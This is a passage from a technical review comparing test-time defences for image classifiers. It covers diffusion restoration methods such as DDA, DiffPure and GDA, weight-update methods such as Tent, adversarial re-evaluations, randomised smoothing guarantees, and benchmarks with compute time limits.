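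SDA doesn't solve the problem with fog either. ConvNeXt-B scored 51.5% on foggy images with no defence, 41.9% with DDA and 44.6% with SDA.

### Corruptions outside ImageNet-C

DDA was much less effective on the unfamiliar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar. At severity 5, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4%, a gain about a third as large as on ImageNet-C. It slightly lowered the accuracy of the stronger networks, from 44.2% to 43.8% for Swin-T and from 47.2% to 46.3% for ConvNeXt-T. DiffPure lowered the accuracy of these two networks by about 15 points each.

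Much of DDA's average gain on ImageNet-C therefore depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. The gain would have been considerably smaller with one noise type instead of three.

ImageNet-W adds a watermark to photographs, because many networks have learned to use watermarks to predict the class. Guo and colleagues found that DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy on it from 37.7% to 52.8%, but changed the accuracy of the four newer networks by less than one percentage point in either direction. Gao and colleagues report a smaller improvement for ResNet-50 from a higher baseline, from 47.4% to 58.3%.

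### Small batches and sorted images

Image order and batch size do not affect DDA, but they strongly affect Tent, whose changes to the classifier accumulate from batch to batch. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one corruption type at a time.

| Method and conditions | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.7 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| DDA, any order or batch size | 29.7 | 44.2 | 49.4 |
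| Tent, shuffled, batches of 64 | 37.8 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Tent, sorted by class, batches of 64 | 10.4 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Tent, shuffled, one image at a time | 11.4 | 35.6 | 45.8 |

With large, shuffled batches, Tent beat DDA by eight to ten points for these networks, and it needs no diffusion model. When the images arrived sorted by class, Tent did worse than no defence. On a mixture of all 15 corruption types, with shuffled batches of 64, Tent's accuracy was only 6.5% for ResNet-50 but 47.4% for ConvNeXt-T, which is still better than DDA.

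Guo and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on 12 image streams that differed in image order and in the balance of classes and corruptions. Mean accuracy was 18.3% with no defence, 4.2% with Tent, 29.3% with DDA and 31.6% with SDA. UniTTA, a method designed for irregular streams, reached 30.3% without using a diffusion model to restore the images.

Model updates that need little compute remain a strong alternative to diffusion restoration under suitable conditions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports an average gain of 13.3 percentage points for Tent over all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics, without gradient steps, accounted for 12.2 of those points.

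### GDA and its conflicting figures for DDA

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, replaced DDA's thumbnail with three other kinds of guidance. At each denoising step, a program computes three quantities and moves the picture in the direction that improves them together:

- **Style:** how well the picture matches a phrase such as "photo-realistic", according to CLIP.
- **Content:** whether each patch of the picture still resembles the same patch of the input more than it resembles other patches, judged by the diffusion network's internal features.
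- **Marginal entropy:** MEMO's objective, computed over 16 altered copies of the picture, except that the gradient changes the picture instead of the weights.

The classifier then uses either the original or the restored picture, whichever gives the prediction with lower entropy.

Their results for DDA look very different from those of Gao and colleagues. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent.

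| Method | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.6 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.1 |
| DDA | 33.4 | 26.8 | 39.7 | 47.9 |
| GDA | 37.0 | 36.2 | 46.5 | 52.0 |

Here DDA helps only with noise and does worse on the other three groups, whereas it improved ResNet-50 on all four in the earlier figures. At least three differences in the set-up could explain the discrepancy.

One factor is severity. These tests used severity 3, at which ResNet-50 still correctly classifies 30% to 50% of the images outside the noise group, so restoration has less to repair but still loses detail.

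The number of denoising steps also differed, with ten here and 50 in the original method. This is probably the most important difference. In Tsai and colleagues' own test on ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 scored 37.0% with no defence, 42.0% with 50-step DDA and 24.2% with ten-step DDA.

Finally, their description of DDA covers the guidance but doesn't mention averaging the two predictions. Without averaging, DDA loses its protection against bad restorations, which matters most for fog and low contrast. No experiment varied these three factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

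Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. DDA's average for ResNet-50 is 36.9% in the detailed breakdown, which is below the 37.3% with no defence, but 38.9% in the main results, which is above it. GDA's accuracy on blur is 36.2% in one comparison and 32.4% in another, and only the lower value fits its reported average of 41.7%.

At severity 5, Tsai and colleagues report that GDA improves modestly on the accuracy Gao and colleagues published for DDA, by 2.1 points with ResNet-50, 2.2 with Swin-T and 0.6 with ConvNeXt-T. The entropy term, GDA's main novelty, contributes between 0.4 and 1.6 of those points. *SteeringTTA* (2025) also found little benefit from this kind of guidance. Adding gradient steps that favoured confident predictions changed DDA's accuracy with ResNet-50 from 31.07% to 31.00%.

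GDA did not clearly outperform methods that adjust the classifier in a ResNet-50 comparison. It averaged 41.7% accuracy, compared with 41.4% for MEMO and 43.9% for Tent. Tent scored highest even though it used batches of only 16 images and was reset to its original weights after each batch.

### Paintings and sketches

Software generates all the fog, blur and noise in these experiments. The closest tests to a natural shift use real pictures in another style, such as those in ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, which contains 50,000 sketches. Tsai and colleagues tested both datasets, this time using 50 steps for DDA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

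| Test set | Classifier | No defence | DDA | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 37.0 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet-R | ConvNeXt-T | 49.8 | 51.8 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet-R | Swin-T | 43.6 | 42.1 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet-R | CLIP | 72.7 | 70.6 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet-50 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ConvNeXt-T | 35.4 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Swin-T | 29.0 | 27.1 | 35.9 |
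| ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP | 50.7 | 44.9 | 55.5 |

DDA helped ResNet-50 on both sets but mostly hurt the other classifiers, which is unsurprising because its guidance preserves the coarse shapes and colours of a drawing. GDA improved all eight results, and its 44.5% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R also beats the 41.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured for MEMO. The entropy term matters more here than on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 scored 39.4% on ImageNet-R without the term and 39.7% with the term and only two altered copies, so the term needs at least eight copies to improve accuracy much.

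Two features of the experiment make GDA look more useful than it is. Tsai and colleagues set the strength of the three kinds of guidance separately for each test set, and for ImageNet-R they compared several values by their accuracy on ImageNet-R itself. A user facing an unknown shift has no labels for such tuning. GDA also relies on CLIP for its style guidance, so anyone who can run GDA could instead use CLIP to classify the original images. CLIP alone classifies 72.7% of ImageNet-R correctly, 28 points more than GDA with ResNet-50.

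### Two Simple Principles and its small test sample

Song and colleagues argue that restoration should preserve the meaning of the image and otherwise change as little as possible. Their method, PDDA, guides denoising by comparing the image being restored with the input in two ways. One compares patches using features from every layer of the diffusion network, and the other takes the pixel-by-pixel difference. The resulting corrections often point in different directions, so PDDA removes from the pixel correction any part that acts along the direction of the patch correction. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, this step alone raised accuracy from 31.9% to 38.3%. For the final prediction, PDDA averages over the original and restored images, as DDA does.

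At severity 5, PDDA, which needs no retraining, scores 38.3% with ResNet-50, 43.9% with Swin-T and 47.0% with ConvNeXt-T, compared with 32.5%, 42.5% and 47.0% for SDA. Taken at face value, the scores make PDDA the best of these methods for ResNet-50 by almost six points.

The comparison is less reliable because Song and colleagues report using 512 images per corruption type, while their figures for the other methods match results from the full test set of 50,000. For a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.383$ and $n = 512$, this is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin for a single corruption type is about ±4 points. The margin for the average over 15 types is about ±1 point if each type used different photographs, and up to ±4 points if all types used the same 512.

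The real sample may have been even smaller than 512 images. All 15 of PDDA's scores with ResNet-50 equal a whole number of correct answers out of 99, which would be extremely unlikely with 512 images. With 99 images, the margins of error grow to nearly ±10 points for one type and at least ±2.4 for the average.

DiffPure scored 22.1% on the sample Song and colleagues used for their detailed comparison, but 16.8% on the full test set. If the sample was easier than the full set, most of PDDA's lead with ResNet-50 would disappear. PDDA led by only 1.4 points with Swin-T and tied with ConvNeXt-T, so those results don't establish an advantage.

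On CIFAR-10-C, PDDA averaged 84.1% accuracy over 19 corruption types, about 16 points more than DDA and 1.4 more than Tent. The difference from DDA is too large to be sampling error. On CIFAR-100-C, PDDA beat DDA by 17 points but was slightly less accurate than Tent.

### Restoration combined with weight updates

If restoration works on noise and weight updates work on most other damage, a combination might do better than either. Raman and colleagues built one called D-TAPE. It keeps two versions of the classifier, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels each test image, the student trains on those labels, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. If the teacher is more confident about the original image than about the restored one, its label comes from the original alone. Otherwise, D-TAPE averages the teacher's logits for the two images.

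D-TAPE was tested on batches of 200 images from CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, going through the 15 corruption types in turn without resetting the weights. The average error was 43.5% with no defence, 33.0% with DDA, 20.3% with Tent and 14.5% with D-TAPE. CoTTA, an earlier method with a teacher and a student but no diffusion model, had 16.2% error. Weight updates therefore account for most of the improvement, and restoration adds perhaps two points, mainly on noise.

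DDA alone raised the error for five of the 15 corruption types, including fog (from 26.0% to 39.1%) and low contrast (from 46.7% to 61.2%). Guo and colleagues found the opposite for low contrast with a smaller network, ResNet-18, whose accuracy rose from 28.0% to 61.5%. The results may differ partly because Raman and colleagues seem to have classified only the restored image when they tested DDA.

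D-TAPE needed its rule for ignoring bad restorations. With both the rule and logit averaging removed, its error rose from 14.5% to 23.7%, worse than Tent's. Error on low-contrast images rose from 10.6% to 41.2% because the classifier was learning from restorations that had made the images harder to recognise.

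## Tests with inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker studies the defence and then looks for images that it gets wrong, whereas the images in a benchmark such as ImageNet-C are fixed in advance. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a search program has tried to alter each one to cause an error. The alterations must stay within a size limit, typically 8 of the 255 brightness levels per colour value on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

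No attack is guaranteed to find every input change that fools the model, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it years later. Researchers therefore give most weight to adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence.

### DiffPure's original results

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.6% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The main alternative was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. The best adversarially trained networks of the same architectures reached 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% on ImageNet.

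DiffPure also seemed to protect against a wider range of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against attacks that limited the change to each colour value scored 49.0% against that kind of attack, but 19.2% against attacks that limited the total change and 4.8% against attacks that slightly warped the picture. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks.

Nie and colleagues tested a version of DiffPure that leaves out the new noise normally added at each denoising step. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. This was a sign of a problem, because the two versions should have been about equally robust if DiffPure worked mainly by removing the attacker's change. Nie and colleagues suggested that the version with less randomness was easier to attack.

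### Better gradients, lower scores

Most attacks rely on a gradient, which measures how a small change to each colour value would affect the classifier's error. With DiffPure, calculating the gradient requires going back through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes more memory than a graphics chip has. Nie and colleagues used a numerical method that reconstructs the steps instead of storing them.

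Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that this method gives poor gradients. They instead calculated the gradient directly through a shortened denoising process, which is also an approximation but a more useful one. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same size limit against PGD and AutoAttack, two standard search programs.

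| Gradient | Search program | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats restoration as leaving the image unchanged | PGD-type search | 81.4% | Nie and colleagues |
| Reconstructed steps | PGD | 74.4% | Lee and Kim |
| Reconstructed steps | AutoAttack | 70.6% | Nie and colleagues |
| Shortened denoising | AutoAttack | 63.6% | Lee and Kim |
| Shortened denoising | PGD | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |

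The defence is essentially the same in every row, so the fall from 81.4% to 46.8% comes from better testing. The defence now ranks below an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, which scored 66.0% under PGD. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar figure for DiffPure, 45.8%, from a separate re-test.

The highest score in the table came from a gradient that leaves out the diffusion model. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this shortcut works well for simple defences such as blurring or JPEG compression, which barely change an image. Diffusion models substantially change even clean images, so the shortcut gives a misleading gradient and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

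On ImageNet, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 38.7%, two points below the original figure. With 512 test images, a difference that small could be due to chance. Their ImageNet search also ran for 20 rounds instead of 200, so the true accuracy may be much lower.

Guidance, which steers denoising towards the input image, lowered accuracy under attack. GDMP, a guided method, fell from 75.6% under the shortcut to 24.1% under Lee and Kim's test. It scored 38.4% without guidance and 6.9% with a different measure of similarity to the input, although that last version had the highest clean accuracy of the three. Guidance preserves the content of the input, including some of the attacker's change. DDA also steers towards the input and averages in the prediction for the unrestored image, so its accuracy on ImageNet-C is no reason to expect it to withstand an attack.

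### Randomness and repeated attempts

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness as the reasons standard attacks had failed against diffusion restoration. Randomness makes the gradient noisy, so a test has to average it over many runs to make it useful. It also makes the score vary between runs, because the same attacked image may be classified correctly after one restoration and wrongly after the next.

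Early evaluations restored each attacked image once and recorded the result. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that a single test underestimates the risk if an attacker can submit the same image again. Suppose each restoration of an attacked image has a 10% chance of leading to a wrong label. One test will usually count the image as safe, but the chance of at least one error in ten independent attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

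In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. They corrected the gradient code and used a stricter measure, in which an image counts as lost if any of several restorations fails. They report that robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure is not directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.8% because of the stricter measure.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. The usual argument for restoration assumes that the diffusion model always produces natural-looking images of the right kind. But the model is itself a trained network with flaws, and an attacker with an accurate gradient can influence what it produces. The DiffPure theorem doesn't rule this out, since it proves only that adding noise narrows the gap between clean and attacked images.

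Other evidence suggests that restoration removes less of the attacker's change than its name implies. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who does not face the usual randomness, and concluded that these defences mostly evade effective attacks without removing the change. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that restoration tends to smooth or redirect the effect of a change and rarely restores the classifier's original response.

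Kassis and colleagues then tried changes made of broad, smooth patterns and report a robust accuracy of about 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *TARO* (2026) confirms this on CIFAR-10, reporting 0.0% for a DiffPure variant. These attacks limit the overall change in the image, as measured by a model of human perception, rather than the change in each colour value, so the drop to zero is partly due to the different limit. The drop is still consistent with the mathematics of restoration, which predicts that coarse disturbances survive at DiffPure's noise levels.

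### Defenders' replies

The simplest response is to restore an image several times and take a vote on its label. Kassis and colleagues found that a majority vote gave "partial but meaningful" protection against attacks with ordinary size limits, though not against the smooth patterns. Lee and Kim found that combining runs raised clean accuracy by up to eight points but left robust accuracy about the same. These findings are compatible because a vote helps when only a few restorations of an image get the wrong label, but if most of them do, adding more makes the wrong result more likely.

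Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger defence that adds noise to the image and removes it eight times, using more noise in the later rounds. It raised robust accuracy from 46.8% to 55.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.7% to 42.2% on ImageNet. It was still about ten points behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but three points ahead of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison on ImageNet. The method averages ten restorations of each ImageNet photograph, and each restoration takes 620 denoising steps, so one photograph requires 6,200 passes through the diffusion model.

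Others retrain the diffusion model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to remove the attacker's changes, and *ADBM* proposes a replacement model for the same purpose. Retraining loses some of the original appeal of DiffPure, which used an existing diffusion model and needed no examples of attacks.

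*TARO* reports that its restoration method remains substantially more robust than DiffPure under the smooth-pattern attack. This result may hold up, but DiffPure's first scores also came from its inventors, who had seriously attempted adaptive testing. Results from an independent attack designed around the new method would be better evidence.

The evidence on combining restoration with adversarial training conflicts. Nie and colleagues found that the combination was more robust than either defence alone. Under Lee and Kim's stronger test, adding restoration lowered the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 69.0% to 58.2%, and more noise lowered it further. Restored images differ from those used in adversarial training, which may explain the loss.

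### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of weak tests by proving that no alteration below a certain size can change the label. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and takes the majority vote. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it, which combines averaging and restoration.

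Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, where $p$ is above one half. A theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) guarantees that the vote stays the same for every alteration with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which now range from 0 to 1.

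The formula follows from the worst case over all classifiers. Changing the image by a distance $r$ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by $r$. The winning label's probability can then fall from $p$ to no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. This bound is above one half when $r$ is less than $R$, so the label keeps its majority.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 noisy copies of the lighthouse photograph with $\sigma = 0.5$, and the classifier labels 9,100 of them "lighthouse". After an allowance for sampling error, the true probability of that label is at least 0.90 with 99.9% confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

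A large radius requires many copies, because a small sample cannot show that $p$ is very close to one. At the same confidence level, the radius is only $1.5\sigma$ if all of 100 copies agree, and $3.2\sigma$ if all of 10,000 do.

The theorem applies to the diffusion model and the classifier as a single function, however well either works, so an attacker cannot break the guarantee by making the diffusion model fail. With a good diffusion model, the classifier gives the same label to more of the copies, which raises $p$ and enlarges the radius.

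Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model and a large classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives their certified accuracy, the share of 1,000 test images that the method labels correctly with a guarantee up to the given radius. The second column converts the radius into an equal change to every colour value of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| Radius | Equal change, in brightness levels out of 255 | Certified accuracy | Best earlier method |
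|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% |

The gain over earlier methods is large at small radii and disappears at larger ones, which require more noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest that with more noise, the diffusion model adds details of the wrong class. The guarantee also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, to 82.8% at the lowest noise level and 60.0% at the highest.

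The guarantee covers much smaller changes than those in the DiffPure tests. A change of four brightness levels to every colour value has a length of about 6.1 at this image size, 12 times the radius at which the 71.1% figure is guaranteed. Kassis and colleagues object to certified defences because a change can exceed the radius and still be invisible to people.

The other drawback is the number of copies. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 per image on ImageNet and 100,000 on CIFAR-10. They limited the computation per copy by estimating the clean image in a single pass of the diffusion model. This was also more accurate than ordinary denoising in many steps, which adds sharp details that may belong to another class. On CIFAR-10, a deterministic sampler with 35 passes did better than the single pass, especially with heavy noise.

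Even with one pass per copy, certification is slow. At the reported CIFAR-10 speed of 825 images per second, 100,000 copies take about two minutes. The reported ImageNet latency is 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Certifying one photograph with 10,000 copies would take over four hours if that figure applies to each copy, or about eight minutes if it applies to a whole batch. A vote over about ten copies is enough to produce a label, but too small a sample to establish the guarantee.

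### Attacked images in a stream

Attacks do more damage to methods such as Tent, which keep adjusting the classifier as images arrive, because an attacked image can also make later predictions worse. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether averaging over altered copies can prevent this. Their method, SAFER, makes four randomly altered copies of each image and blurs or filters every copy to weaken the attacker's change. It gives more weight to versions whose internal features agree with the rest and drops the version that agrees least, which may be the original image. Tent then learns from the combined prediction.

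The tests used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The model was trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The attacker prepared the altered images on a separate model and had no access to the model being tested. The table gives mean accuracy over the four styles, in per cent.

| Method | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
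| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Tent with plain averaging over the copies | 84.3 | 80.4 | 76.8 |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

With every image attacked, Tent did worse than an unadapted network of the same kind, which averaged 37.6%. SAFER recovered most of the loss, but so did simpler defences. Plain averaging came within about three points of SAFER, and JPEG compression, which needs no extra copies of the image, came within four. SAFER's weighting therefore adds modestly to an effect that comes mainly from blurring, filtering or compression.

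SAFER lowers accuracy on clean images slightly for PACS and more for other datasets. On OfficeHome's art images, it lowered Tent's clean accuracy from 56.4% to 51.2%. The standard setting needs about five times as much computation as Tent alone, but two copies of each image plus the original give most of the benefit.

Koziak and Guo also tested an attacker who knows about the random copies and accounts for them. On paintings, SAFER had scored 73.1% against images prepared on the separate model and 73.3% against a stronger standard search program. Against the informed attacker it fell to about 6–7%, not far above the 1–2% of unprotected Tent. Plain averaging did about as badly, so the choice of weights offered no protection. As with DiffPure, much of the apparent robustness depended on randomness that the earlier attacks had not taken into account.

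### DiffPure on ordinary corruptions

DiffPure's success against the first attacks tested on it did not carry over to ImageNet-C either. At severity 5, Gao and colleagues measured 16.8% accuracy for ResNet-50 with DiffPure and 18.7% without it. DiffPure adds too little noise to remove most of a heavy fog or blur. Its randomness can disrupt the gradients an attacker uses, but this doesn't help against fog, which doesn't depend on gradients.

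## Timing measurements and tests with a time limit

The accuracy figures so far come from tests in which each image arrives only after the method has finished the previous one. In use, a camera or a queue of users often determines how fast images arrive. DDA takes about 13.5 seconds to process one ImageNet photograph, and it loses its whole accuracy gain on ImageNet-C when images arrive as fast as the plain classifier can process them.

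### Seconds per image

Zhang and colleagues timed averaging and MEMO with ResNet-50 on a machine with four Intel Xeon processors and one Nvidia TITAN RTX graphics chip. Their fastest method classifies a single copy of the image after adjusting the batch-normalisation statistics.

| Method | Seconds per image | Multiple of the single-copy time |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy, adjusted statistics | 0.025 | 1 |
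| Averaging, 4 copies | 0.063 | 2.5 |
| MEMO, 4 copies | 0.104 | 4.1 |
| Averaging, 64 copies | 0.774 | 31 |
| MEMO, 64 copies | 0.975 | 39 |

When there are many copies, making them takes most of the time. The program created the AugMix copies one after another, and each extra copy added about 12 milliseconds. Classifying a copy takes far less time. Sreeram and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on a batch of 64 images in 38.7 milliseconds, or 0.6 milliseconds per image, though they used a newer chip, an RTX 4080. Making the copies in parallel should therefore save a lot of time, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but the classifier would still need 64 forward passes. Crops and mirror images are also simpler to make than AugMix copies, so the standard 30-copy policy probably takes less time than these timings suggest.

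The single-copy method is a strong competitor. It gave most of MEMO's improvement on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50, in about 1/39 of the time.

Gao and colleagues timed MEMO and the two restoration methods on an RTX 2080 Ti, processing one image at a time with ResNet-50. The accuracy column shows results on ImageNet-C at severity 5, where ResNet-50 alone scores 18.7%.

| Method | Seconds per image | Accuracy |
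|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 0.7 | 24.7% |
| DDA | 13.5 | 29.7% |
| DiffPure | 31.7 | 16.8% |

DDA is faster than DiffPure, even though it adds more noise, because it takes 50 denoising steps instead of DiffPure's 150. Each DDA step takes longer (0.27 seconds against 0.21), probably because of the guidance. A faster sampler cut DDA's time to 2.4 seconds but lowered its accuracy.

DDA raises ResNet-50's accuracy five points more than MEMO does, but takes 19 times as long. MEMO also takes extra time with newer networks, but in the same tests it lowered Swin-T's accuracy from 33.1% to 29.5% and raised ConvNeXt-B's by only 0.2 points.

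These speeds also slow down research. At 13.5 seconds per image, running DDA on all 50,000 photographs for each of the 15 corruption types would take about 117 days on one such chip. This is probably one reason some restoration papers test on only a few hundred images.

### A test in which the images keep coming

Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, built a benchmark in which slow methods miss part of the data. Batches arrive at a constant rate, equal to the speed of the plain classifier. For each batch, the test follows one of two paths:

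1. If the method is free, it processes the batch, and its predictions count.
2. If the method is still busy with an earlier batch, the classifier labels the new one without it. For methods that change the weights, this is the most recently updated classifier.

A method's relative adaptation speed $C$ measures how far it falls behind. If the stream delivers $r$ batches per second and the method can process $R$, then

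$$C = \left\lceil \frac{r}{R} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A method with $C = 3$ processes every third batch. Despite its name, a higher $C$ means a slower method. Alfarra and colleagues recalculated $C$ throughout each run by timing both the method and the plain classifier, so that differences in hardware would partly cancel out.

The tests covered 15 methods, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one corruption type at a time. Each method processed images in batches of 64, except MEMO, which works on single images. The table gives the average error for seven of the methods. EATA and SAR are refinements of Tent that skip images likely to produce harmful updates.

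| Method | $C$ | Error with no time limit | Error with the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| AdaBN | 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

DDA cut the error by 17.6 percentage points when it had unlimited time, but did not reduce it under the time limit. AdaBN, which only recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics, performed as well under the time limit as without it, and its error under the limit was 13.5 points lower than DDA's.

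With no time limit, DDA's error is 64.4%, about six points lower than the 70.3% implied by Gao and colleagues' accuracy figure. Alfarra and colleagues used the official code and recommended settings, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. It does not affect the result under the time limit.

### Why DDA's gain vanishes

DDA's 82.0% error is almost entirely due to its slowness. The 50,000 test images make 782 batches of up to 64. DDA is still processing the first batch when the other 781 arrive, and could not take another before batch 811. It restores 64 of the 50,000 images, or 0.13%. Its full gain of 17.6 points on those images lowers the average error by only 0.02 points, which rounds to no change.

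For any method that treats each image separately, a simple formula gives roughly the same answer. Let $E_0$ be the error with no defence and $E_1$ the method's error with unlimited time. Then

$$E(C) \approx E_0 - \frac{E_0 - E_1}{C}$$

Under the time limit, MEMO processes one image in 54, or 926 of the 50,000. It gains 5.7 points with unlimited time, so processing only 1/54 of the images should gain about 0.1 points. This predicts an error of 81.9%, which matches the reported figure.

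The formula also shows how much faster DDA would have to become. The next table assumes that the speed-up costs no accuracy.

| $C$ for DDA | Share of images restored | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 810 | 0.1% | 82.0% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 73.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 64.4% |

Making DDA ten times faster would lower its error by 0.2 points. Even at half the speed of the plain classifier, DDA would do worse than AdaBN. To match AdaBN, it would have to restore 77% of the images, and because $C$ is a whole number, it could only do so by keeping up with the stream completely.

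Methods that change the classifier can lose far less accuracy for the same delay. CoTTA processes only about eight of the 782 batches, yet its error rises by just 6.5 points to 68.0%. This is close to AdaBN's error, probably because the classifier that handles the missed batches still recomputes its batch-normalisation statistics. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that DDA carries nothing over from one image to the next.

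A time limit can help methods that learn from the stream. Alfarra and colleagues also ran the corruption types one after another without resetting the weights. Tent's error was 84.6% with no time limit and 65.6% with one, averaged over 11 orderings. Making fewer updates seems to have kept Tent from overfitting to the earlier corruptions.

*MIRA* (2026), which describes an extension of Tent, uses the same protocol and finds that the time limit also shrinks the difference between similar methods. The extension's lead over Tent fell from 2.3 percentage points to just under one on ImageNet-C, and from 2.3 to 0.4 on ImageNet-R.

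### DDA and AdaBN by type of damage

Even with no time limit, DDA's advantage over AdaBN comes from the noise types. In tests by Alfarra and colleagues, the average error on the three kinds of noise was 58.5% for DDA and 84.5% for AdaBN. On the other 12 corruption types, AdaBN was slightly better, at 64.6% against 65.9%. AdaBN is also much faster than DDA, since recomputing the batch-normalization statistics takes almost no extra time.

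However, AdaBN needs a batch of images with similar damage, which this benchmark always provides. When Gao and colleagues mixed all 15 corruption types in one stream, recomputing the statistics lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.3%, from 18.7% with no defence. If such a stream also arrives at full speed, neither method helps, because DDA restores almost no images and AdaBN lowers accuracy.

### Deadlines in milliseconds

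Sreeram and colleagues object to several features of this protocol. It measures time relative to the classifier's own speed, whereas real deadlines are set in milliseconds. It also assumes that a second copy of the classifier can label the missed batches without using extra resources, which may not be possible on a small device.

Alfarra and colleagues tried a stricter version in which missed batches receive random labels. Tent's error rose to 87.0% and EATA's to 85.3%, both worse than the 82.0% with no defence. They did not report results for MEMO or DDA, but the same arithmetic gives errors of about 99.5% and 99.9%.

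A third objection concerns methods that barely miss the deadline. On the RTX 4080, AdaBN took 41.1 milliseconds per batch, while batches arrived every 39.9 milliseconds. AdaBN handles only half of the batches if it must wait for the next one to arrive whenever it is late, but 97% if a memory buffer can hold one waiting batch. Its strong result in the earlier benchmark therefore depends partly on the assumption that it is exactly as fast as the plain classifier.

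Sreeram and colleagues replaced the single test with three measures of usefulness, each for a different kind of time pressure.

**Hard deadlines.** Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses any that it can't process. Usefulness is the share of batches served, $\alpha$, times the accuracy on those batches. If the plain classifier serves everything with accuracy $a_0$, a slower method is better only if

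$$\text{accuracy on served batches} > \frac{a_0}{\alpha}$$

A method that serves half the batches must be twice as accurate as the plain classifier. With $a_0$ at 18.2%, even a perfectly accurate method would have to serve more than 18.2% of the batches.

**Impatient users.** Every prediction counts, but a correct one is worth less if it is late. For a delay $d$ beyond the plain classifier's own time $\lambda$, its value is

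$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T-\lambda)}$$

The threshold $T$ is the total waiting time at which a correct prediction loses half its value. The tests used thresholds from 50 milliseconds, for an app that should respond instantly, to one second.

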